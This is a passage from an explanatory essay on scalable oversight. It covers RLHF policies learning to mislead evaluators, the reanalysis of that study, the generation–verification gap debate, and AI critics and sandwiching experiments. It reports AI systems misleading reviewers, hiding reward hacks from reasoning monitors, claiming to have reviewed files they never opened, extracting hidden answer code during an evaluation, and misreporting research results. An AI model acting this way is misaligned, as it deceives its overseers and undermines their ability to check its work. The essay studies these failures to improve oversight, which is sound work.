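The researchers then tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could automatically flag bad programs. A similar probe had been almost perfect at detecting bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but on the policy trained with RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing. This may be because a policy can write a wrong but convincing program without representing it internally as wrong.

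### What the reanalysis found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* On the reading task, both reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument without the passage, so they could score the argument on how plausible it sounded but not on whether it was true.

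The policy was missing most of the passage too. The training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, although Llama 2 could read 4,096. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to identify the right answer, and it classified about 86–88% of them as insufficient. When they reran the original training, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. As in the earlier case, the policy had few right answers to select from, so it could not learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

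The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about 35% of the prompts and limited each program to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense programs for reasons unrelated to human judgement, though nobody has tested how much of the effect it explains.

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. To fit the longer text, they replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. They also asked the policy to reason before it answered and changed the reward model's instructions. In this corrected experiment, the policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The policy's reward increased in both experiments.

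They also tried the new model and instructions with the old, truncated inputs. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the passage mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so this run does not support their statement that the missing information caused all of the reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better). I would put much more weight on the large gain with the full passage than on this difference, because the original fall was only about two points from a level already near chance.

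Two of the three settings remain untested. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment or the one with the task-specific reward model, even though that model also lacked the passage. They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often the corrected policy's remaining mistakes would fool people.

Wen and colleagues answered that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They wanted to imitate evaluators who don't have time to check a long article, and noted that judges in earlier experiments on AI debate had not seen the full text of the story either. They said they had not prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They added that truncation is common in popular training software and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

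This answer is only partly convincing. The judges in the debate experiments had help that these reward models lacked, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. The 2024 paper also presented its training as standard practice and did not mention that the reward models never saw the passage, so a reader would reasonably have taken the results as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. Still, withholding information from a reward model is different from rewarding deception, and Wen and colleagues are right that their policy learned to mislead people without anyone asking it to.

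Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true in theory that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers train on feedback from paid annotators.

### What the two studies support together

The bugs affected the training but not the human study. Evaluators could read the passage, and they accepted more wrong answers after training than before. So the experiment still shows that a policy can learn to persuade a reward model, and that what it learns can also persuade people who have more information than the reward model had. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF raises false positive rates by 24 points, because developers normally try to give their reward models the text that the questions are about.

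The runs on the reading task suggest that the result depends on how much information the reward carries about R*. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the reward model could not see the passage and reached 72% when it could. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy also rose, and the policy fooled people much less than under the flawed rewards. The runs used different models and instructions, so the comparison is not clean, but their results are all consistent with this explanation.

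This supports the optimists where the missing information is available, because better accuracy can outweigh more convincing mistakes. If the corrected policy's mistakes were as convincing as those in the original experiment, the false positive rate would rise from 46.7% to 70.2%. But wrong answers fell from 51% to 28% of the total, so the share of answers that were both wrong and approved would still fall, from about 24% to 20%.

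The pessimists worry about tasks where developers have no such information to add. Chandna and colleagues could fix the reward because the passage existed and a model could read it. If neither the evaluators nor the reward model can tell whether an answer is right, training resembles the original experiment even when the code has no bugs. Wen and colleagues note that developers might not notice, because outputs that mislead the evaluators can also mislead a developer who checks a few by hand.

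### Hidden shortcuts in written reasoning

A training accident at Google shows a related effect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning, and cites the case as an example of why the company does not normally penalise what a model writes there.

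Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small run that was not part of any production model. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of it in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to the signs in the solutions, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

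Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. But no human evaluator misjudged the quality of finished work. The penalty affected what the model disclosed about its methods, and Google could still find the hidden shortcuts by examining the solutions.

### Persuasion by more capable systems

The policies that Wen and colleagues trained were small, and newer systems are far more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An evaluator who can resist a skilled human advocate may therefore still be vulnerable to a policy trained to win approval.

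Grading should be easier for the evaluator than these tests are. A person deciding whether to donate has no answer key, and donating may be a good decision, so a successful appeal is not necessarily a false positive. A grader is looking for mistakes, often with the source text or a way to run the program, and can reject an eloquent answer because one quotation is false. This helps less with answers about the novel, because the labeller has time to check only a few quotations and may have little besides the policy's own argument to help her choose them.

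## Whether checking work is easier than producing it

A grader who can reject an answer by finding one false quotation has an easier job than whoever wrote it. Optimists about AI oversight think checking work is easier than producing it in most fields, so people could supervise systems much better at the work than they are. Researchers call the difference in difficulty between producing a good output and recognising one the generation–verification gap. If the gap is wide, a policy can improve a lot before it reaches the judgement limit.

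Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who both worked on the 2017 paper that scaled up RLHF, defended the premise that checking work is easier than producing it in separate 2022 essays. Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* relies on it to support OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do most alignment research while people concentrate on judging the results. Christiano, responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that people couldn't verify such contributions, thought that verification was much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike makes the same claim about academic research, but concedes that nobody really knows how well the proposed oversight methods work.

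### Problems that are hard to solve and quick to check

In computing, factoring a number is a precise example of work that is easier to check than to produce. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, one can divide 8,051 by each prime number in turn. The first to work is the 23rd prime, 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but confirming them takes a split second.

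NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class of those it can also solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they do, there are problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly.

Leike argues that similar cases are common in everyday life. Football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play, and people compare phones they could never build. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that a team of engineers may need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, while checking that the site works takes little time. Christiano gives examples from research and engineering, and several are conditional. He says software is easier to check than to write if the checker can use it, get clear explanations and see good tests. Judging a machine-learning result,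 he adds, usually requires more than the paper, such as the code or an independent replication.

Leike's most relevant evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. Yet when the organisers sent the same submissions to two committees, the committees agreed on 77% of decisions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe the results of such experiments much less favourably, noting that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they were reviewed again.

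Both descriptions can be right. Suppose each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers. If they chose at random, they would agree on about 63. If they instead agree on 77, each rejects 11 or 12 of the 25 papers that the other accepted. So twelve hours of reviewing does provide information, but not much about which of the better papers deserve a place. The experiment also compares human verdicts only with each other, so it can't show how often either committee was right about R*. Leike claims only that the premise seems true for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

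### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the computing model proves much less than it seems to. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the model shows only that checking is easier than solving for problems of that kind. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano considers verification generally easy, and that this assumption accounts for most of the difference between their views of AI. Some readers thought this misdescribed Christiano's position.

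Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. Anyone who can program can do it. But no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops, so a checker who must handle any program has an impossible task.

When a problem has a single right answer, checking a proposed answer is never much harder than solving the problem. Anyone who can solve it can compare their own answer with the proposed one. This is little help in overseeing a more capable policy, because the evaluator may be unable to solve the problem.

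Christiano replies that the evaluator doesn't have to accept whatever work is submitted. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one too close to six inches to judge, you can ask for a taller one. If you can't tell whether a program stops, you can ask for one that obviously does.

This policy can mean rejecting good work, which Leike illustrates with prime numbers. Suppose an AI system writes code that depends on a certain number being prime. The system can guess this reliably but can't give any evidence. The evaluator has to reject the code, because they can't tell a correct guess from an attempt to slip in a bug. People would then have to use slower code or do the task themselves. Leike thinks automated alignment research could tolerate a lot of this inefficiency, partly because such a system wouldn't be competing directly in a market. A company selling a product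 would find it harder to reject good work for lack of evidence.

Rejecting doubtful work protects the evaluator only if the work that seems obviously right to her usually is right. Wentworth replied to Christiano that an adversary would look for cases that fool both the evaluator and her procedure. The question is then which kinds of work allow such cases.

### A sudoku, a bridge and a research plan

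To check a completed sudoku, you confirm that the printed digits are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9. A grid that passes is correct, regardless of who filled it in or why. A bridge design and a five-year research plan are harder to check, for several reasons.

| | Sudoku solution | Bridge design | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | A short, complete set of rules | Standards for strength, safety and cost | Partly a matter of expert judgement |
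| What the evaluator checks | 27 rows, columns and boxes | Calculations for a list of expected loads | The steps, and whether they address the right question |
| If something is missing | A cell is empty | The list may reveal it | The plan may still look complete |
| When a failure becomes visible | Immediately | Sometimes decades later | After the research, if at all |
| How a dishonest author could pass | Impossible | By exploiting a danger that isn't on the list | By writing what reviewers tend to like |

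Engineers can check every calculation in a bridge design and still miss a danger that nobody calculated. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened, because wind made the deck twist in a way that its designers had not considered. Wentworth argues that much of an expert's skill is knowing which questions to ask. A non-expert may therefore not know what to check. Someone who hires a programmer, for example, can see whether the program runs but may not think to ask whether anyone else will be able to modify it.

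AI systems already produce work with such gaps. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, asked 12 AI agents to review collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those it didn't tell the user. In runs with misleading reports, the agent missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where it opened every file. Smyth and colleagues found the gaps by comparing each report with a record of what the agent had done. This worked because the user had specified the files in advance, but nobody has a similar list of the questions a research plan should address.

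Delay causes a different problem, because even an attentive evaluator can't observe a consequence that hasn't happened yet. Leike describes a hypothetical AI system that designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body but can't explain the prediction. A trial wouldn't reveal side effects that take many years to appear. Leike accepts that people with AI assistance would then be no better at evaluating drugs than the system is at designing them.

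Nutritional supplements show what can happen when checking is expensive. Buyers can't tell what a pill contains without laboratory equipment, and Leike notes that supplements often lack the listed amount of the active ingredient or contain unhealthy contamination. This can happen even if sellers aren't especially cunning, because customers can't tell which sellers are honest and so can't reward them.

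### When the author is selected to pass

Like those sellers, a policy trained on approval gains from flaws that its evaluators miss. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* called this the main problem with handing alignment research to AI. Leike had pointed out that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers couldn't convince one another either. This is a good argument about research by people who are mostly trying to be right, but it is weaker for a policy that thousands of rounds of training have made better at winning approval.

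Leike also recognises that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to evaluate. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal triggers. A reviewer who has never heard of this technique could approve the training code. If the reviewer can't safely run the code, Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw.

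The amount of work to be checked matters too. Suppose a plan has 200 steps and a reviewer has time to examine 20, chosen at random. If a careless author has left five mistakes in random places, the reviewer has a 41% chance of examining at least one of them. If an author has hidden a single mistake, the chance is 10%. It is lower if the reviewer always looks in the same places and the author knows where.

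Christiano thinks a meaningful chance of detecting mistakes is enough to delegate work. If the same author submits 20 plans, each with one hidden mistake, the reviewer has an 88% chance of examining at least one mistake and can then stop trusting the author. This is reassuring if the plans that got through earlier did only limited damage, but much less so if the first bad plan could cause a disaster.

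Christiano also argues that confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it. If an AI system points to the line that contains a security hole, a person can usually confirm the hole or demonstrate the attack. AI critics could then take over most of the searching from people. But finding many flaws doesn't show that none are left, and a developer needs some reason to believe that none are left before using the code.

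Wentworth and Christiano also disagree about what to infer from the shortage of known cases in which people can't recognise a flaw even after someone points it out. Wentworth thinks the shortage is very weak evidence that such cases are rare, because people would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common. Christiano suggests looking for milder cases, where recognising the flaw takes ten or a hundred hours, in fields where the truth eventually comes out. His approach is more useful because it gives researchers something to measure.

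### Two tests on AI research

Research is the most important case for Leike's plan, and two groups have recently asked AI agents to do it. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. The agents had six days, $3,000 in model credit and access to powerful computers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for the conference.

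They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, run hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. They had started with ideas similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as general findings. One reviewer said it was "a huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal existed. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

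Kirgis and colleagues see signs of a gap between generating and verifying research here, because AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but the agents couldn't use them to write a better paper. They also acknowledge that they can't tell whether their automated reviewer was recognising quality or would have rejected any paper. The same doubt applies to some extent to the human experts, who knew that AI had written the papers and had no good one to compare them with. Given their detailed reasons, the experts were very likely right, but we can learn almost nothing from two correct rejections about how often such experts would accept a convincing paper that was wrong.

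The checking also took expertise and time. The reviewers had already spent months on the same questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because in-depth grading takes experts days. The agents' mistakes were also easy to catch, since Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their results and, if anything, the agents gave up attractive claims too readily.

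The AI authors in the second test were less candid. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared their results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Adjusted for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Fable achieved no real improvement.

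Both models still reported better results. They had repeated almost identical training runs, so a useless method could look good by luck. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method does nothing. A reader can't distinguish this from a real gain without knowing how many runs there were. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch AI's researchers found the problem by checking each result and reading the transcripts, in which Fable had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such a model's research carefully, which makes delegating it less useful.

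Other evidence suggests that reading the finished paper is not enough. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that scientists found integrity problems in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, and that the work showed the limits of checking only the final manuscript.

In both detailed tests, people could tell that the work was poor. This supports Leike and Christiano against the view that humans already can't evaluate today's AI research. But the evaluators either had months of experience with the exact question, or had full transcripts and a better result to compare the work with. A developer judging a new idea from a more capable system may have the transcripts, but won't have a human solution to compare it with.

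### A limit that moves

Evaluators have trouble even with tasks that a program can score. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, and Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Reading a passing score takes almost no effort, but someone then has to find out how the model got it.

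In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people need for it, so harder tasks take more human time to calibrate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than its earlier ones. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Measurement is therefore taking more human time, but METR's staff could still recognise bad work in their own field.

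These results make it hard to tie the limit of human judgement to any one level of AI capability. A proof that a computer can check may be far beyond any human mathematician and still be safe to accept, while a short research plan by a mediocre author may be impossible to judge for years. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* notes that even within alignment research, some parts seem easier to evaluate than others. The limit also depends on the evaluator and the author's incentives. An expert with the transcripts can reject a paper that would fool a conference reviewer who has three hours to review it, and a paper from an honest author is easier to judge than one from a policy trained to get papers accepted.

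Better tools can increase how much humans can validate, sometimes quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, measured how well AI systems find errors in papers that evaluate government policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, the best models of February 2026 found five in six, and by July one model found 99%. The 99% figure comes from tests with one error at a time, each of a kind the researchers had already catalogued, so it doesn't measure how often the same system would notice kinds of error missing from the catalogue.

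## AI critics that help a human evaluator

In critique assistance, an AI critic lists possible flaws in a policy's output, and a person checks each one and then decides the label. The critic may be a second model or the policy itself. Critique assistance is one of the simplest kinds of scalable oversight, which covers methods that let a weaker evaluator reliably supervise a stronger system.

### Checking one flaw instead of the whole answer

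Critique assistance relies on Christiano's point that a flaw is much easier to confirm than to find. Suppose the labeller is judging an answer about the novel, and the critic reports that the main quotation comes from chapter 41, where the narrator is repeating a neighbour's lie. She can check this in chapter 41 within a few minutes, so she doesn't have to trust the critic or read the rest of the book.

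Some flaws are harder to confirm. If the critic objects that the answer misunderstands the narrator's character, the evaluator may have to read the whole book to decide whether the critic is right. An empty list of flaws is good evidence that the answer has none only if the critic usually finds the flaws that exist.

An evaluator who accepts half of all wrong answers when she works alone has a false positive rate of 50%. If a critic points out a real flaw in 70% of wrong answers, and she rejects 90% of those and judges the rest as she did before, the rate falls to 22%. If she instead takes the lack of criticism as a sign that an answer is right, and accepts 90% of the rest, the rate is 34%. If she trusted a critic that never mentioned a flaw in the same way, the rate would rise to 90%. Invented flaws can also lead her to reject right answers, and checking them uses up her fifteen minutes.

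A critic may also leave out flaws it can detect. If its training rewards criticism that people find helpful, it gains nothing by pointing out a real flaw that they can't confirm. If one model both writes and criticises the answer, and developers reward it when people approve of the answer, exposing its own mistakes lowers its reward.

### Critics for summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise the summaries. Labellers then listed every flaw they could find, with or without eight criticisms from the model. With the criticisms, they found about 50% more flaws, although the largest increase was in minor ones.

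To check whether labellers were just accepting bad criticisms, the researchers also asked people to write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. The critic's help raised the share of hidden flaws that labellers found from 27% to 45%, so they still missed more than half. The share of their criticisms that the summaries' writers considered valid hardly changed (73% alone and 71% with help).

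Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which labellers found no flaws rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. But the larger models improved even faster as critics, so they were more likely to write a helpful criticism of their own flawed summaries. This supports the optimistic view, which depends on critics keeping up with policies. However, the researchers saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and didn't know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning, which their models had not gone through.

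Another experiment tested whether models mention all the flaws they detect. It compared two ways of picking the better summary from a pair: by the model's own estimate of whether each was flawed, or by the severity of the flaws it named and a person confirmed. The model's estimate led to better choices, and the difference did not shrink with larger models. This suggests that the models had relevant knowledge they did not put into words, although the estimate may also have relied on clues such as a labeller's writing style. On addition problems and a reading test, choosing by the named flaws worked better.

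McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that writes criticisms of computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and then ranked several criticisms of the altered code. Because they knew about the bug, they could easily tell whether a criticism had caught it. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time.

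CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. When contractors edited its reviews, the results were about as thorough as the originals and contained fewer false or trivial complaints. So the contractors mostly helped by removing bad complaints, and they rarely pointed out bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

The critic could also find problems outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", and asked people to review the answers in which it reported a problem. They agreed in 24% of cases that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critic, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison somewhat favors the critic because people reviewed only answers the critic had flagged, but picking out doubtful answers is itself useful.

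Catching more bugs doesn't guarantee more accurate labels. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a direct test in which people judged whether programs were correct without running them. Those with an AI critic did better on average, but the difference could have been noise, and Leike called the verdict "a resounding 'maybe'".

### Measuring with planted flaws

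The hidden flaws in summaries and the inserted bugs in code are examples of what Leike calls tampering. Nobody can measure how many flaws an evaluator misses without knowing where they are, and tampering avoids this problem by adding known flaws. In the earlier talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes it as a randomised trial. Researchers add a flaw to a copy of a real answer. They may not know how good the original was, but they know the altered version is worse. Each evaluator sees one version, with or without an AI assistant, and tries to find the flaw.

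An audience member objected that evaluators might detect the editing rather than the flaw. Leike agreed that this could be a problem, especially if an AI system planted the flaw, because an AI assistant might recognise text that another system had been asked to spoil.

Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. The inserted bugs in the CriticGPT study were more severe and harder for people to find than the natural bugs in its test set, partly because contractors had tried to choose bugs that a critic sometimes missed. The natural bugs were easier to find because a person had already caught all of them. Neither set contained natural bugs that nobody had noticed, which a developer most needs to know about.

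Training can widen the mismatch between planted and natural flaws. Suppose that assisted evaluators find 80% of planted flaws and 80% of natural flaws that resemble them, but only 10% of other natural flaws. If nine in ten natural flaws resemble the planted ones, the evaluators find 73% of natural flaws. Training then removes mostly the flaws they can find. Once half of the remaining natural flaws are unlike the planted ones, the evaluators find only 45% of them, even though they still find 80% of the original planted flaws.

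Leike proposes training models to plant flaws that are as subtle and severe as possible. This would make the test harder and could reveal weaknesses before a policy exploits them. The test still can't measure the detection rate for flaws that the planting model didn't think of.

### Sandwiching a model between non-experts and experts

Another approach uses a model's natural mistakes. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in 2021 and called it "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than ordinary participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check how well they did. The participants are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, except that experts can judge the results.

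Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022) tested a simplified version that used known answers in place of experts. Participants could ask a chatbot anything, so the study tested general assistance rather than a list of flaws. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. The other was QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question.

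| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts on MMLU, untimed readers on QuALITY (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either the model alone or people without it, which was an encouraging result for such a simple method. But the figures come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues had removed the best participant from each of the two groups of five, because those two beat the model without help and so didn't fit the design. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real overseer would not. They were sometimes confidently wrong, too. On the MMLU questions where their combined vote showed the highest possible confidence, 99%, they were right 81% of the time.

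### Why the help has to beat agreeing with the model

Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 75% of the time will also be right 75% of the time. If evaluators with an assistant do no better, the developer could have used the model's answers as the labels, which would repeat its mistakes. Some earlier experiments made this baseline too easy to beat by having an AI adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so anyone who always agreed scored only 50%. In practice, evaluators will often know that a model is usually right and be tempted to agree with it.

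Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used this stricter test in *Confirmation bias*. In Study 1, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first guess, discussed the question with a chatbot and then answered again. They knew the chatbot was usually right. Its direct answers were correct on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

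Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71% after the conversations, but agreeing with the model every time would have given 75%. The group that read both arguments reached 73% and the other group 69%, but the planned analysis found no significant benefit from the arguments. An exploratory analysis suggested that the arguments helped on questions where the model was wrong.

Participants gave the right answer 72 times when the model's direct answer was wrong. The overall accuracy implies that they also gave a wrong answer about 100 times when the model was right. Consulting the model in this way is therefore better than simply accepting its direct answers only if accepting a wrong answer is at least 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for a security check, but for ordinary training labels, accepting the direct answers would have been better. The 72 successes weren't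 all due to human judgement, because in 20 of them the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

In Study 2, 106 freelancers had much more time. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read the answer of a model that was again right 75% of the time, then researched online for about twenty minutes. Half also received a list of research questions the model had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experts thought only about 40% of the research questions were likely to be useful, so better ones might have helped.

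After their research, participants were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A long answer contains many true statements, and confirming them can make a false conclusion look better supported. Misleading web pages may also have contributed. Ten other people, who saw no AI answers, also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study.

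Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the data from Bowman's experiment. On MMLU, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. A second dataset showed the same pattern. This casts doubt on the idea that cross-examining the model explained the gains. Participants may instead have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. However, the longer conversations could also be a sign of harder questions.

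A rough calculation supports this. If people know 43% of the MMLU answers and guess among four options on the rest, they score 57%, as the participants did alone. If they use the answers of a model that is right 57% of the time instead of guessing, they score 76%, close to the observed 75%. This assumes that people recognise which answers they know and that the model does equally well on the others. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below the observed 77%. In QuALITY, participants could ask the model for a quotation and search the passage for it. Recchia and colleagues also found no link there between longer conversations and mistakes.

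Gains from combining what people and models know will shrink as models learn what only people knew. Gains from checking quotations may last longer. Neither study by Recchia and colleagues tested a critic that pointed to specific errors, so their results are evidence against loosely structured help rather than against critique assistance as a whole.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, got more accurate results by combining human raters with an AI fact-checker than by relying on the fact-checker alone. They asked people to check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini. The fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, while a majority vote of the human raters was correct on 80.6%. The fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed. On the 280 sentences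 where its confidence was 62% or less, people were more accurate (71.3%, compared with 60.5% for the fact-checker). Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then compared nine kinds of AI assistance on the difficult sentences. Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict did better than unassisted raters where the fact-checker was right, but worse where it was wrong. Only showing search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. With this help and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

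This is the best evidence here that assistance can add to what the AI system already provides, but the gain depends on how well the system's confidence matches its accuracy. By the paper's figures, about three-quarters of the remaining mistakes were in sentences that the fact-checker had judged with high confidence and no person had checked. The benefit also disappeared in a later round, when raters had more practice and showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

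### Critics in everyday use

Software companies now use AI critics on a large scale. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that an AI reviewer examined every pull request (proposed code change) inside OpenAI, and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer was part of the same model that wrote code. According to OpenAI figures in ZenML's *Deploying agentic code review at scale with GPT-5-Codex*, developers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. These numbers suggest that many comments were useful, but they don't measure how many flaws the reviewer missed. Trębacz warned that developers might rely on the reviewer too much and that models might learn to game it.

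GitHub's ReviewBench estimates how much AI code reviewers miss, using issues that reviewers have already confirmed. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on software, reported in October that the top-ranked system found 26% of the issues and that 87.8% of its comments were correct. This is far below the 99% that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured on policy papers, though the tasks are too different to compare directly.

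Under the same assumptions as before, a critic that finds 26% of flaws would lower the labeller's false positive rate only from 50% to about 40%, if she stayed equally careful. If she became less careful when it reported no flaw, and accepted more than about 64% of the flawed answers it missed, she would do worse than alone. Some reviewers are already less careful about bugs. Foma quotes a team leader at the software company Linear who no longer reads changes line by line because AI agents do most of the searching for bugs.

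*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

If evaluators share one AI critic, their mistakes could also become more alike. In a very small experiment, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gave four people the same AI critique of a research paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement might mean the critique was informative, or that everyone overlooked what it left out.

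A list of flaws also leaves out a human reviewer's confusion. Allspaw (2026) argues in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection* that when an experienced engineer can't understand a change, that is itself a finding, because the code may be too complex or its purpose unclear. A critic that explains the code might remove the confusion without fixing its cause. Evaluators who follow Christiano's advice to reject work they can't assess would then be less likely to recognize such work.

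## Debate and chains of overseers

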